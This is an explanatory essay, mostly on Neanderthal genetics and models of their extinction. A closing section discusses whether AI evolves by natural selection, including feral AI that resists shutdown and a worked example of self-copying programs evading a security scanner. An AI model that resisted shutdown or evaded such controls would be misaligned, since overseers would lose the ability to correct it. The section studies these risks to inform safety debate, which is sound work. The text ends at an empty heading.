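The Altai was at the eastern edge of the Neanderthals' range, so its population may have been unusual. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues obtained genetic data from 27 late Neanderthals at ten sites in Belgium and France. They found no close relatives among the individuals they could compare and no sign of recent inbreeding in the Goyet genome. They conclude that these Neanderthals lived in larger or better-connected groups than those in Siberia.

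Inbreeding also occurred among modern humans. Sümer and colleagues used a stricter definition of a long stretch and found that matching stretches made up 5.2% and 7.2% of the genomes of two modern humans who lived in Germany and Czechia about 45,000 years ago. The figure for the Vindija Neanderthal was 7.0% on the same measure.

### Did their genes deteriorate?

In a small population, harmful mutations can become common by chance, a process called drift. In *Q&A* (2017), Kelley Harris and Rasmus Nielsen estimate from computer simulations that drift made Neanderthals at least 40% less fit than the modern humans they met. The figure depends on assumptions about how harmful the mutations were. Neanderthals also lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, which would be surprising with such a handicap unless they competed mainly with each other.

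Bossoms Mesa and colleagues compared early and late Neanderthals for signs of genetic deterioration. They found no significant increase in harmful mutations, no increase in matching stretches of DNA and no decline in variation. This is evidence against a gradual genetic collapse, although a small increase would be hard to detect with only five high-quality Neanderthal genomes. The results do not rule out that Neanderthals always carried many harmful mutations and managed well enough until they had competitors.

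### Thorin's lineage

Slimak and colleagues studied the genome of Thorin, a late Neanderthal from Grotte Mandrin. They conclude that his ancestors separated from those of other late Neanderthals about 105,000 years ago and had no detectable interbreeding with them for the next 50,000 years, although some lived in neighbouring regions. Long stretches where the DNA inherited from each parent matches are also more common in his genome than in those of other late European Neanderthals. Slimak and colleagues suggest that such isolation made Neanderthals vulnerable when they met modern humans, who had wide social networks.

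The length of this isolation depends on when Thorin lived. The dates of his remains and the layers around them put him between 52,000 and 42,000 years ago, and recent excavations favour the later end. But his mitochondrial DNA has accumulated so few mutations that he seems to have lived about 100,000 years ago. If he did, he lived soon after his lineage separated, and there was no long isolation. Slimak and colleagues think mutation rates varied between lineages, which would make the genetic date too old. Chemical traces in one of his teeth also support a more recent date, because they indicate a cold, open landscape instead of the forests of the earlier period.

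Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found a maternal lineage related to Thorin's in a tooth from Couvin, Belgium, whose genetic age also conflicts with the age of the surrounding layer. Thorin's relatives may therefore have been widespread. The genomes suggest that some late Neanderthal groups were isolated and others were not, so isolation can't fully explain why they all disappeared.

### Earlier declines and replacements

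Neanderthals had lost ground before their final disappearance. Fotiadou and colleagues found that 20 of 22 late Neanderthals, from Spain to the Caucasus, belonged to one maternal lineage that began to diversify about 65,000 years ago. Earlier European Neanderthals mostly belonged to other lineages. Archaeological sites from 70,000 to 60,000 years ago are concentrated in southern France, and later ones are more widely spread. Fotiadou and colleagues infer that Neanderthals retreated to a small area during a cold period and that their descendants then resettled much of Europe. Massilani and colleagues report that Neanderthals related to those in Europe also replaced the earlier population in the Altai between about 110,000 and 70,000 years ago.

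When earlier Neanderthal groups died out, other Neanderthals took their place, but modern humans took the place of the last groups. Fotiadou and colleagues estimate that the effective population of late Neanderthals fell sharply from about 44,500 years ago and reached its lowest point about 42,000 years ago, when modern humans were already in Europe.

This estimate uses only mitochondrial DNA, and the method can mistake a population divided into separate groups for a shrinking one. The estimate does not necessarily conflict with the steady level of variation that Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found. Their best genome comes from a Neanderthal who lived about 45,000 years ago, before the estimated decline. Variation also disappears slowly. An effective population that fell to 300 and stayed there for 2,500 years, or about 86 generations, would lose only about 13% of its variation.

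### When the two groups interbred

Admixture is the entry of one population's genes into another through interbreeding. People whose ancestors lived outside Africa get about 2% to 3% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Researchers can date the admixture because parents' chromosomes exchange pieces each time they form eggs or sperm, which breaks the Neanderthal segments into shorter ones. After t generations, the average length of a segment is roughly

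L = 100/t centimorgans.

A centimorgan is a length of chromosome with about a 1% chance of breaking in this way in each generation. Segments average about 1.25 centimorgans after 80 generations and about 0.06 after 1,600, which is roughly the number of generations from the admixture to the present. Very old genomes therefore give much more precise dates for the admixture than the genomes of living people do.

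Sümer and colleagues analysed genomes from Ranis and from Zlatý kůň, a site in Czechia, and estimated that the people there lived 56 to 98 generations after the Neanderthal admixture. At 29 years per generation, and with a radiocarbon date for one of the Ranis individuals, this puts the admixture between 49,000 and 45,000 years ago. Also in 2024, Leonardo Iasi and colleagues compared more than 300 ancient and present-day genomes and estimated that the admixture lasted about 7,000 years, from 50,500 to 43,500 years ago. Earlier estimates were less certain, and the widest range in *An Extended Admixture Pulse Model Reveals the Limitations to Human–Neandertal Introgression Dating* is 86,000 to 37,000 years ago.

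Li and colleagues found evidence that modern humans had also passed genes to Neanderthals much earlier, about 200,000 to 250,000 years ago and again about 100,000 to 120,000 years ago. They estimate that 2.5% to 3.7% of the Neanderthal genome came from modern humans. Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA may have a similar origin. In later Neanderthals, it resembles that of modern humans more than that of the earliest known Neanderthals. *Deeply divergent archaic mitochondrial genome provides lower time boundary* (Posth, Wißing and colleagues, 2017) attributes this to even earlier gene flow from Africa.

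Bossoms Mesa and colleagues count 16 Neanderthals from the past 50,000 years with suitable DNA, and none has a recent modern human ancestor. In contrast, all 13 modern humans from Eurasia with genomes more than 40,000 years old have Neanderthal ancestry, and four of them had a Neanderthal ancestor only 4 to 10 generations earlier. Children of mixed couples may usually have grown up among modern humans, or those who lived among Neanderthals may have left few descendants. Perhaps only a few Neanderthal groups took in modern humans, and nobody has found those groups' remains.

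### Modern humans who did not last

Modern humans entered Eurasia several times before they settled it permanently. A skull fragment from Apidima Cave in Greece may belong to a modern human who lived about 210,000 years ago, though some researchers doubt the identification. A jaw from Misliya Cave in Israel is roughly 180,000 years old. Modern humans also lived at Skhul and Qafzeh in Israel between about 120,000 and 90,000 years ago, but the fossils from that region dated to about 60,000 years ago are Neanderthal. Researchers now believe these early modern human lineages died out (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025, *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*).

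At Grotte Mandrin, Neanderthals returned after the modern humans had left and used the site for about 10,000 years. The evidence that the earlier occupants were modern humans is mainly one child's tooth and the style of their tools. Sümer and colleagues argue that any modern humans outside Africa more than 50,000 years ago did not belong to the population from which today's non-Africans descend, because that population had not yet mixed with Neanderthals.

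These failures don't show that Neanderthals were better competitors. The early groups may have been very small, or may have disappeared because the climate changed. Their brains may also have differed from ours, since the rounded shape of modern human brains developed gradually and became typical only within about the last 100,000 years.

The people of Ranis and Zlatý kůň are a closer comparison, because they lived only about 80 generations after the Neanderthal admixture they shared with the ancestors of all living non-Africans. Their brains can hardly have differed much from those of their successful relatives, yet they have no known descendants. Sümer and colleagues estimate that their effective population was about 300. Other modern humans of the time also left few or no descendants. *Initial Upper Palaeolithic humans in Europe had recent Neanderthal ancestry* cites a man from Ust'-Ishim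 in Siberia and another from Oase in Romania, neither of whom has a specific genetic link to later Eurasians.

Modern humans' abilities did not guarantee that any particular group would survive. Those abilities may still have helped modern humans as a whole, for example by allowing new groups to keep arriving after earlier ones had failed. But the new groups also had to come from a large enough population, and population size could have mattered even if Neanderthals were just as capable.

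### In what sense Neanderthals are extinct

Billions of people descend from some Neanderthals, so the lineage is not extinct in the strict sense of having left no descendants. Different people inherited different segments, which allowed Benjamin Vernot and Joshua Akey in 2014 to recover about a fifth of the Neanderthal genome from fewer than 700 living people. If 6.5 billion people each have 2% Neanderthal DNA, together they carry as much of it as 130 million Neanderthals would, far more than ever lived at one time.

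No Neanderthal population exists today, and nobody has their anatomy or way of life. Some of their lineages seem to have died out completely. Thorin's relatives, for example, apparently left no DNA in living people. The Neanderthal DNA in living people is slightly closer to that of a Neanderthal from Croatia than to that of one from Goyet, in Belgium, so Bossoms Mesa and colleagues think most of the interbreeding happened outside northwestern Europe. The Neanderthals of Belgium may have left few or no descendants.

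Harris and Nielsen suggest that Neanderthals may have merged with a modern human population about ten times as large, rather than dying out. In that case, Neanderthals would have contributed roughly 10% of the combined population's genes. Harris and Nielsen think natural selection later reduced this to the 2% to 3% found today, because much of the Neanderthal DNA was harmful. They cite a study of 51 ancient modern humans in which the older individuals had more Neanderthal DNA.

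The genomes from Ranis and Zlatý kůň leave little time for such a reduction, because those people lived some 80 generations after the admixture and already had only about 2.9% Neanderthal DNA. Either selection removed most of an original 10% very quickly, or the original share was smaller and most Neanderthals never became part of the modern human population.

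## Which models of Neanderthal extinction need modern humans to be superior

Bones and genes show roughly when and where Neanderthals disappeared. To study why, researchers use models to calculate what would have followed from assumptions about births, deaths, movement and competition. Some models give modern humans an advantage, while others treat the two groups as equals or leave modern humans out.

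### Models with an advantage

Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, asked whether a changing climate could explain why the Neanderthals' territory shrank. They compared a mostly mild period from 43,300 to 40,200 years ago, a very cold one that lasted until 38,600 years ago, and another mild one until 36,500 years ago. For each period, they combined the locations of dated archaeological sites with a climate simulation. A computer program then found the conditions typical of Neanderthal sites and of modern human sites, and mapped where else in Europe those conditions existed.

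In the first two periods, the maps for Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped widely. Banks and colleagues then took the conditions in which Neanderthals had lived during the cold period and looked for them in the mild period that followed. Those conditions had become more widespread, yet Neanderthals now lived only around the Mediterranean, while modern humans had spread through much of central and southern Europe. Since the climate should have let Neanderthals occupy a larger territory, the researchers concluded that competition had driven them out.

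However, they did not simulate competition. They inferred it by ruling out climate, but disease or a shortage of births could also have left good land empty. They had only nine Neanderthal sites for the cold period and five for the last period. Four of those five were in areas that most versions of the map marked as suitable, but those areas covered 57% of the region, so the match could easily be due to chance.

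The dates are another problem. If Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, as most researchers now think, either some of the later sites are older than their radiocarbon dates suggest or someone else lived there. Banks and colleagues also assumed that Neanderthals made the Châtelperronian tools, which Slimak and colleagues now attribute to modern humans.

In *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (2016), William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki added culture to the Lotka–Volterra equations, which predict when one competitor eliminates another. In their model, a larger population maintains a higher level of culture, such as better tools and hunting methods, and this allows the same land to support more people. A small group of modern humans with enough of a cultural lead can therefore grow until it eliminates a larger Neanderthal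 population.

A simple example shows why culture could matter so much. Suppose a region can support either 1,000 Neanderthals or 1,000 modern humans, and each person uses up 80% as much of what the other group needs as of what their own group needs. Both groups then survive, with about 556 people each. If better techniques let the region support 1,500 modern humans, Neanderthals die out.

Modern humans need an advantage in this model, but it doesn't have to be a better brain. Gilpin and colleagues considered groups that were equally good at learning but had different levels of culture, as well as groups that differed in learning ability. It is hard to check whether modern humans started with a cultural lead, because archaeologists have no single measure of culture, and the two groups' stone tools in the Levant had earlier been very similar.

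In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020), the climate scientist Axel Timmermann compared several possible causes in one model. He simulated how Neanderthal and modern human populations grew, spread, competed and interbred as the climate of the last ice age changed. Abrupt climate changes affected Neanderthals in some regions, especially northern Europe, but did not eliminate them everywhere. The model produced a realistic extinction only when he made modern humans considerably better at exploiting scarce food.

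This is the strongest of the three claims, because it implies that Neanderthals would not have gone extinct unless modern humans had an advantage. But it applies only to the causes Timmermann compared. He did not test whether small, isolated groups could have died out through inbreeding or a lack of partners.

### Replacement by migration and chance

A year after the cultural model, Feldman published another in which neither group has an advantage. Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, treat the population of Europe as a fixed number of bands. When a band dies out, an offshoot of another band takes over its territory. Every band is equally likely to die out and equally likely to supply the replacement, whichever species it belongs to. Occasionally a band of modern humans arrives from Africa and may take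 the vacant territory instead.

The make-up of the population then changes by drift, like the frequency of a gene that has no effect on survival. If bands move only from Africa to Europe, modern humans are certain to replace Neanderthals eventually, because later migrants can bring modern humans back to Europe whenever they die out there, but no migrants can bring back Neanderthals.

To see how chance alone could do this, suppose Europe has room for 100 bands and one of them is modern. If no more bands arrive, all the bands in Europe will eventually descend from just one of these 100. The bands are equal, so there is a 1% chance that the modern one will be that ancestor. Now suppose that 300 modern bands each get an independent chance of this kind. The probability that at least one succeeds is

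1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

So a process in which each band nearly always fails can still have a predictable result.

The example simplifies the published model. It counts only bands that have already found a territory. In the model, a newly arrived band has about a 1 in 100 chance of finding one, so 300 established bands would require about 30,000 arrivals. The example also treats the bands' attempts as independent, whereas in the model descendants of bands that arrived at different times live in Europe together and may take it over jointly. Finally, the model doesn't stop arrivals at 300, so replacement is certain instead of 95% likely.

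These 30,000 arrivals could take 300,000 years. In the main simulations, one band arrives for every ten that die out, so 30,000 arrivals would require 300,000 band deaths, or 3,000 for each of the 100 territories. The estimate assumes that a territory changes hands once a century. More frequent migration would shorten the time, but nobody knows how often bands arrived.

Kolodny and Feldman leave out most of this waiting time when they compare the model with the archaeological record. They count only the last stretch in which each species made up at least 10% of the bands, because archaeologists would probably miss a smaller presence. Modern humans reached Eurasia several times before they settled there permanently, so a long period of failed attempts is possible, but archaeologists have found traces of only a few.

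The length of the final overlap between the two species helps test the neutral model, since chance usually works more slowly than a strong advantage. Kolodny and Feldman assumed an overlap of 12,000 years. For a population of 5,000 people in bands of 50, they could reject the neutral model only if each territory changed hands less often than about once every 500 years. If the overlap lasted 5,000 years, that cutoff would be about once every 200 years. Recent traditional societies replaced one another about once every 80 to 1,250 years, but most of these were large farming groups, so they are a poor guide to Ice Age hunters.

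Kolodny and Feldman also let bands move in both directions. The species with the larger home population then usually wins, because it sends out more bands and because those bands can take over a small population more easily than a large one. When Africa had ten times as many bands as Europe and equal numbers migrated each way, Neanderthals won only about 10% of the time.

### How much difference an advantage would make

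The same kind of calculation can include an advantage. Suppose a modern band is r times as likely as a Neanderthal band to supply the replacement when a band dies out. The chance that the descendants of one modern band take over all N territories is

(1 − r⁻¹)/(1 − r⁻ᴺ),

which approaches 1/N as r approaches 1. For 100 territories, this gives the following results.

| r | Chance that one modern band takes over | Chance that at least one of 300 does |
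|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.6% | 83% |
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 1.05 | 4.8% | almost 100% |

About 61 established bands with a 5% advantage would have the same chance of success as 300 with no advantage. But modern humans would probably also win with a 1% disadvantage if enough of them kept arriving. To tell these cases apart, we need to know how many bands arrived, not just that modern humans won.

Kolodny and Feldman estimate that chance would outweigh a fitness advantage of up to about 0.01% across the whole population, and that it might outweigh an advantage of up to 1% where only hundreds or thousands of people were in contact. They still consider it unlikely that the two species were equally fit, given their different bodies and genes.

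They also suggest evidence that could distinguish chance from a strong advantage. A group with a strong advantage should keep increasing once it is established. Under drift, modern humans might have become common across Europe, then declined sharply before taking over. Neanderthals did return to Grotte Mandrin after modern humans had left, but one site doesn't show that modern humans had been common across the continent.

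### Small populations that die out by themselves

Two other models leave out modern humans. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) applies software that conservation biologists use to estimate the risk to endangered animals. It gives Neanderthals the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers, so it does not assume they were less capable. It simulates populations of 50 to 5,000 people over 10,000 years, ten times for each setting.

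Inbreeding alone was rarely enough to cause extinction. If Neanderthals carried as many hidden harmful mutations as modern humans do, only populations that began with 50 people were at risk. Even if all Neanderthals had lived in 100 isolated bands of that size, each with an independent 1 in 10 chance of dying out, the chance of every band dying out would be 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

Allee effects were more dangerous. An Allee effect is a fall in individual survival or reproduction when a population becomes small or sparse, for example because people have trouble finding partners or enough help with hunting and childcare. Vaesen and colleagues used the formula

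E = p₀N/(N + A),

where E is the share of women who give birth in a year, p₀ is that share in a very large population, N is the number of people and A is the strength of the effect. They set p₀ at 33%, or one birth every three years. In a population of 1,000 with A at 301, the share falls to 25%, or one birth about every four years. All ten simulated populations with these values died out. With A at 200, women gave birth every 3.6 years, and at least one of the ten died out.

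Vaesen and colleagues consider these birth intervals realistic because recent hunter-gatherer women give birth every 2.3 to 5.4 years. But nobody has measured A for Neanderthals. The researchers searched for values of A high enough to cause extinction, then checked that the resulting birth intervals were plausible. The fact that four-year intervals are common among hunter-gatherers doesn't show that low population numbers lengthened the interval among Neanderthals.

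The formula is also implausible for large populations. In a simpler version of the model, a population of 70,000 dies out if Allee effects lengthen the interval between births to 3.84 years. This requires A to be about 19,600, which means that women in a population of 19,600 would give birth only once every six years. People who live in small groups find partners among their neighbours, so a population of that size should have had little trouble finding them unless something kept the groups apart.

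Vaesen and colleagues suggest that by settling between Neanderthal groups, modern humans made it harder for those groups to exchange partners and help one another. Their presence alone would then have contributed to the extinction, even if they were no better at finding food. This would also help to explain why Neanderthals survived for so long with a small population and then disappeared soon after modern humans spread. Vaesen and colleagues' other explanation is that a small population can last a very long time before it has enough bad luck at once to die out.

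In *Living on the edge* (2019), Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues asked how small a change in births or deaths could have caused the extinction. Their simulation began with 35,000 women, half of a high estimate of the Neanderthal population, in three regions of Europe with some migration between them. Birth and death rates varied at random from year to year around averages taken from hunter-gatherers and great apes. They ran each version of the simulation 10,000 times and counted the population as extinct once it fell below 5,000.

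With the starting values, the population met this definition of extinction within 10,000 years in 26% of the simulations. Lowering the birth rate of women aged 18 to 20 by 2.7% raised the figure to 53%. An 8% reduction led to extinction after about 4,800 years on average. Cutting infants' chance of survival by only 0.4% also led to extinction in about 10,000 years.

A small change has a large effect in this model because the starting population is neither growing nor shrinking, and the change compounds over 10,000 years. A population that shrinks by 0.02% a year falls from 35,000 to below 5,000 in that time, while a slight change in the other direction would have made it grow. In reality, a shrinking population often has more food for each person, which raises births and lowers deaths, but the model leaves this effect out. Its definition of extinction, a population below 5,000, is also generous,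 since some researchers put the entire Neanderthal population at about that size.

Even if births did fall, the model does not show why. Degioanni and colleagues suggest that young women may have had too little food, because of either a worsening climate or competition with modern humans. If competition was the reason, the fall in births would be an effect of modern humans' superiority at getting food, even though the model does not include them.

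### Interbreeding as a cause

The Neanderthals' genes could also have disappeared into a much larger modern human population. Amadei and colleagues model this process, which they call genetic dilution. In their model, modern humans repeatedly join Neanderthal groups and have children with them, and neither species' genes offer any advantage. If newcomers replace a fraction χ of a group each time, the share of Neanderthal gene variants left after j arrivals is

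q = (1 − χ)ʲ.

If newcomers make up 5% of the group once a century, the Neanderthal share of its genes falls below 1% after 90 arrivals, or 9,000 years. Amadei and colleagues use a stricter standard, requiring 99% of people to have two modern copies of a given gene. They find that this could happen in 10,000 to 30,000 years if newcomers arrived every 50 to 150 years and made up between 0.8% and 8% of the group each time. If the two species overlapped for only 5,000 years and newcomers arrived once a century, they would have to make up about 10% of the group each time.

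The model assumes that the supply of modern humans is effectively unlimited and that Neanderthal genes never dilute theirs. The first assumption is reasonable if modern humans were much more numerous. But the model predicts that most of the last Neanderthals had largely modern genomes, and those studied so far did not. The Neanderthal from Vindija in Croatia had only about 2% modern human ancestry, less than a much older one from Siberia did. Amadei and colleagues suggest that these Neanderthals came from unusually isolated groups. That could be true of a few, but it doesn't explain well why none of the 16 late Neanderthals with suitable DNA had a recent modern human ancestor.

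### How genomes overturned an earlier result

An older model led to the opposite conclusion, that the two species hardly interbred at all. *Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion* (Currat and Excoffier, 2004) simulates modern humans spreading across a map of Europe from the Near East. They replace Neanderthals because they use local resources better, which allows each area to support more modern humans. The researchers assumed this advantage and investigated how much interbreeding could have taken place along the way.

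Their evidence came from mitochondrial DNA. None of the more than 4,000 living Europeans tested had the Neanderthal kind. Currat and Excoffier calculated that even rare interbreeding would have made it common today. Neanderthal DNA that entered a small group of modern humans at the edge of their expansion would multiply as the group grew, and descendants would carry it into the next area. In the basic version of their model, one successful case of interbreeding for every ten areas would have given 38% of today's Europeans Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA. Two cases in each area would have given it to more than 95%.

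They concluded that at most 120 such cases had occurred in all of Europe over more than 12,000 years. They inferred that Neanderthal women and modern human men were almost completely unable to have fertile children together, and that Neanderthals and modern humans were probably separate species.

Six years later, researchers published a draft of the Neanderthal genome, which showed that people outside Africa have Neanderthal ancestors. Currat and Excoffier's simulations had relied on mitochondrial DNA, a small part of the genome that only mothers pass on. A child of a Neanderthal father and a modern human mother inherits no Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA, although half of the child's other DNA comes from the father. A woman's mitochondrial DNA also disappears from her line if she has only sons, and natural selection may have worked against the Neanderthal kind. The simulations may have correctly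 described what happens to neutral DNA inherited only from mothers, but Currat and Excoffier were wrong to treat mitochondrial DNA as a reliable record of all interbreeding.

Better data could change the results of other models in the same way. Kolodny and Feldman's test depends on how long the two species overlapped, and Banks and colleagues' maps depend on who made which tools. Researchers have revised their views on both since those models appeared.

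### Sufficient causes and actual causes

A sufficient cause, one that could have produced an outcome by itself, is an actual cause only if it did contribute. Suppose a house burns down and an investigator shows that faulty wiring could have started the fire. This refutes the claim that only arson could explain the fire, but it doesn't show that the wiring started it, since someone may still have set it.

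A similar argument about Neanderthals fails because the models without an advantage show that migration and chance could have led modern humans to replace them. Many researchers inferred from this replacement that modern humans were superior, and then looked for what made them so. But the replacement alone is not evidence of superiority, which has to be shown from other evidence, such as tools, diet or population density.

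The models do not show that modern humans had no advantage. Kolodny and Feldman, like Vaesen and colleagues, offer their models as null hypotheses, simple explanations to keep unless the evidence rules them out. But the evidence is so sparse that it can rule out very little. The length of the overlap and the number of people in Europe are so uncertain that a model giving modern humans a moderate advantage would often pass the same tests.

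Several causes may also have acted together. For example, a cold period could have reduced the number of Neanderthals, modern humans could have separated the remaining groups, and a slightly better way of getting food could have determined who settled the empty land. Each would then have contributed, even if none was sufficient alone. Or there may have been more than one sufficient cause, so that Neanderthals would have died out without any one of them.

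Simplicity is a reason to consider the neutral models first, but it isn't strong evidence that they are true. They make fewer assumptions about differences between the species, but they rely on other assumptions about migration, birth rates and isolation that are just as hard to check.

### What specialists think

Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, surveyed specialists on which explanations they favour. They emailed 622 researchers who had recently published on Neanderthals, about 29% of whom responded, and recruited others through Twitter. In total, 216 people rated at least one of 11 possible causes from 0 to 6 for how much it had contributed to the extinction.

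| Possible cause | Average score |
|---|---|
| Population size | 4.44 |
| Climate | 3.20 |
| Social advantages of modern humans | 3.19 |
| Inbreeding | 3.12 |
| Chance variation in births, deaths and sex ratio | 3.03 |
| Epidemics | 2.76 |
| Allee effects | 2.74 |
| Economic advantages of modern humans | 2.63 |
| Technological advantages of modern humans | 2.60 |
| Cognitive advantages of modern humans | 2.19 |
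| Physical advantages of modern humans | 1.51 |

Respondents put population size clearly first among the causes, and agreed about it more than about any other. They disagreed most about technological, social, cognitive and economic advantages. Superior intelligence therefore had little support on average, but some specialists rated it highly. Respondents' answers had no clear connection with their political and social attitudes, although others in the field had suspected one.

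The survey has limits as evidence. Most of the researchers invited did not respond, and those who did may differ from those who didn't. Krist Vaesen, who led the survey, had published his own demographic model two years earlier, though the team did not email anyone affiliated with his faculty at Leiden. The respondents had read many of the same papers, so their 216 responses are not independent evidence.

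Choosing population size as the main cause also doesn't settle whether modern humans were superior. A respondent could believe that Neanderthals died out because there were so few of them, and that there were so few because they were worse at getting food.

### Why modern humans had the larger population

Several of the neutral models depend on a large supply of modern humans from outside Europe. If modern humans were more numerous because they were more capable, these models implicitly include the effects of that advantage.

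Modern humans could also have outnumbered Neanderthals without being more capable, because Africa had more habitable land. Africa has about three times the area of Europe, and glaciers and cold steppe made much of the Neanderthals' territory hard to live in. Genetic evidence suggests that modern humans had the larger population over the long term, but Kolodny and Feldman mention archaeological accounts in which populations across much of Africa were small at about the time of the replacement.

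The direction of migration matters too. No one has found evidence that Neanderthals lived in Africa. Perhaps modern humans were better at living in unfamiliar places, but deserts, tropical diseases or the people already there could also have kept Neanderthals out. In Kolodny and Feldman's model, one-way migration makes replacement certain whatever the sizes of the two populations. An ability that allowed only modern humans to migrate could therefore have decided the outcome, even if their bands did no better than Neanderthal bands once they reached Europe.

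Comparing the two species' population densities on the same land controls for the difference in their territories. Kolodny and Feldman cite estimates that population density rose between twofold and tenfold in many parts of Europe during the overlap and the 10,000 years after it. If modern humans could feed several times as many people on the same land, they had the kind of advantage that leads to competitive exclusion in the Lotka–Volterra equations.

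Kolodny and Feldman think the new tools and art of the period, and perhaps the population growth, may have resulted from the expansion instead of causing it. Modern humans were entering new environments and meeting people with different techniques, which could have led to a burst of invention. They point out that the full set of new tools and behaviour did not appear in Siberia, East Asia and Australia until 10,000 to 20,000 years later, although modern humans had already settled there.

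The timing of population growth could help decide between these explanations. If modern humans already lived more densely than Neanderthals when they first settled a region, under a similar climate, they probably arrived with an advantage. If their numbers rose only after Neanderthals had gone, the growth can't explain the replacement. To tell the difference, archaeologists would need to date sites to within a few centuries, which is difficult so close to the limit of radiocarbon dating.

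## Are AI systems subject to natural selection?

Hendrycks argues that AI development will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, and that selection will favour selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich accept that the conditions may hold but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, since dogs vary, resemble their parents and have different numbers of puppies, but breeders have made many dogs gentler and more obedient.

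### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Lewontin's conditions are a minimum, and populations that meet them can be more or less Darwinian. Boudry and Friederich take this idea from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which compares evolving populations along several dimensions. The clearest cases have plenty of variation, reliable copying and gradual change. Marginal cases lack some of these features. Empires grow at different rates, for example, but it is hard to say when one has reproduced. Most computer viruses copy themselves but have no source of mutations.

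AI systems can be copied more accurately than organisms. When a cell copies its DNA, it makes about one error per 100,000 letters, which proofreading and repair reduce to at most about one per 10 billion. That is accurate enough to preserve useful traits while still producing some new ones. Software copying can be more accurate because a computer can check a copy against the original and correct any difference. But a million exact copies of an AI model have no inherited differences, so selection among them changes nothing unless variation comes from a source other than copying errors.

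A second dimension is the source of variation. Mutations in organisms arise whether or not they are useful, and most are small. Boudry and Friederich point out that Hendrycks does not say whether variation in AI will come from copying errors or from designers, or whether the changes will be small or large. Developers can replace a whole design at once, whereas a lineage of animals has to keep functioning at every step.

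Animals inherit nearly everything from their parents, so their ancestry forms a branching tree. AI lineages mix much more, because companies copy competitors' methods and build on models that others have released. Boudry and Friederich think this makes natural selection much weaker, since a useful trait can spread even if the lineage where it began does not.

But borrowing can also speed up adaptation. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks compares it to bacteria acquiring antibiotic resistance by taking genes from unrelated bacteria. A language model might similarly work out which abilities it needs to survive, then find code that provides them. Its evolution would be less like that of animals but possibly much faster.

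Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important dimension. Engineers use their understanding of physics to decide which aircraft designs to try and which to keep. Choosing which to keep matters more, because even random variation can lead to a desirable result if someone chooses well among the variants. Natural selection, by contrast, favors traits that are useful now even if they will cause trouble later.

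### AI as a domesticated species

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are fully domesticated so far. Developers decided what to build, change and release when they made GPT-5, for example. It did not come from GPT-4 making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild. Developers can also discard systems that seem deceitful or power-hungry, much as breeders get rid of dogs that bite.

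They accuse Hendrycks of moving between two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI development meets the minimal definition, which includes breeding, but his prediction of selfishness relies on selection that nobody directs. His definition of "selfish" as helping to spread one's own information has a similar problem. The genes of cocker spaniels spread because people like floppy ears, so by this definition they could be called selfish regardless of how the dogs treat people.

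Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. Boudry and Friederich would call those systems domesticated because people would choose which ones to copy.

Hendrycks expects competition between companies to override people's preference for safe AI. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has helped make flying safer, because passengers want safety and regulators demand it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed the airline's security failures, and the resulting settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

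They admit that AI differs from these technologies. It has many more uses, so it can fail in more ways, and even its developers don't understand much of how it works. But they point out that farmers also bred crops for thousands of years without knowing how heredity worked. The farmers sometimes accidentally bred poisonous potatoes, but nothing in the process favoured selfishness. Airline crashes are public and cost the airline money, so the comparison with airlines is weaker where customers can't tell that an AI system is unsafe, or where the harm falls on other people.

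Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would probably come to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they became feral, meaning that they copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money over many generations. But they think highly intelligent systems might plan their own successors, in which case selection would not be blind even without human control. That may be a good reason not to call the process natural selection, but people could still lose control of it.

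### Evolvable AI and the problem of escape

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on this danger in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they use "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They think such systems may soon emerge. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without that control. This is nearly the same as the distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

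They do not think an evolving system has to be more intelligent than people to be dangerous. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release about the paper, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of mammals without any intelligence. If this is right, the selection argument doesn't depend on the large gap in ability that the capability argument requires.

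Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million self-copying programs are spreading and one in 1,000 can sometimes evade a security scanner. Each scan deletes 99% of the ordinary programs but only half of the evasive ones. After two scans, about 100 ordinary programs and 250 evasive ones remain, so the evasive share has risen from 0.1% to 71%.

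The scans have also deleted more than 99.9% of all the programs. The evasive ones will recover only if they more than double between scans. Imperfect control therefore favours evasion whenever copies inherit the ability to evade, but it can still eliminate programs that copy themselves slowly.

According to the press release, human control over AI reproduction must be centralised and "absolute and complete". *Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper on the ethics of robots that evolve, had already proposed centralised control of their reproduction. Its reasoning also did not depend on superintelligence, since physical robots with animal-level intelligence could do significant harm.

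### Many breeders

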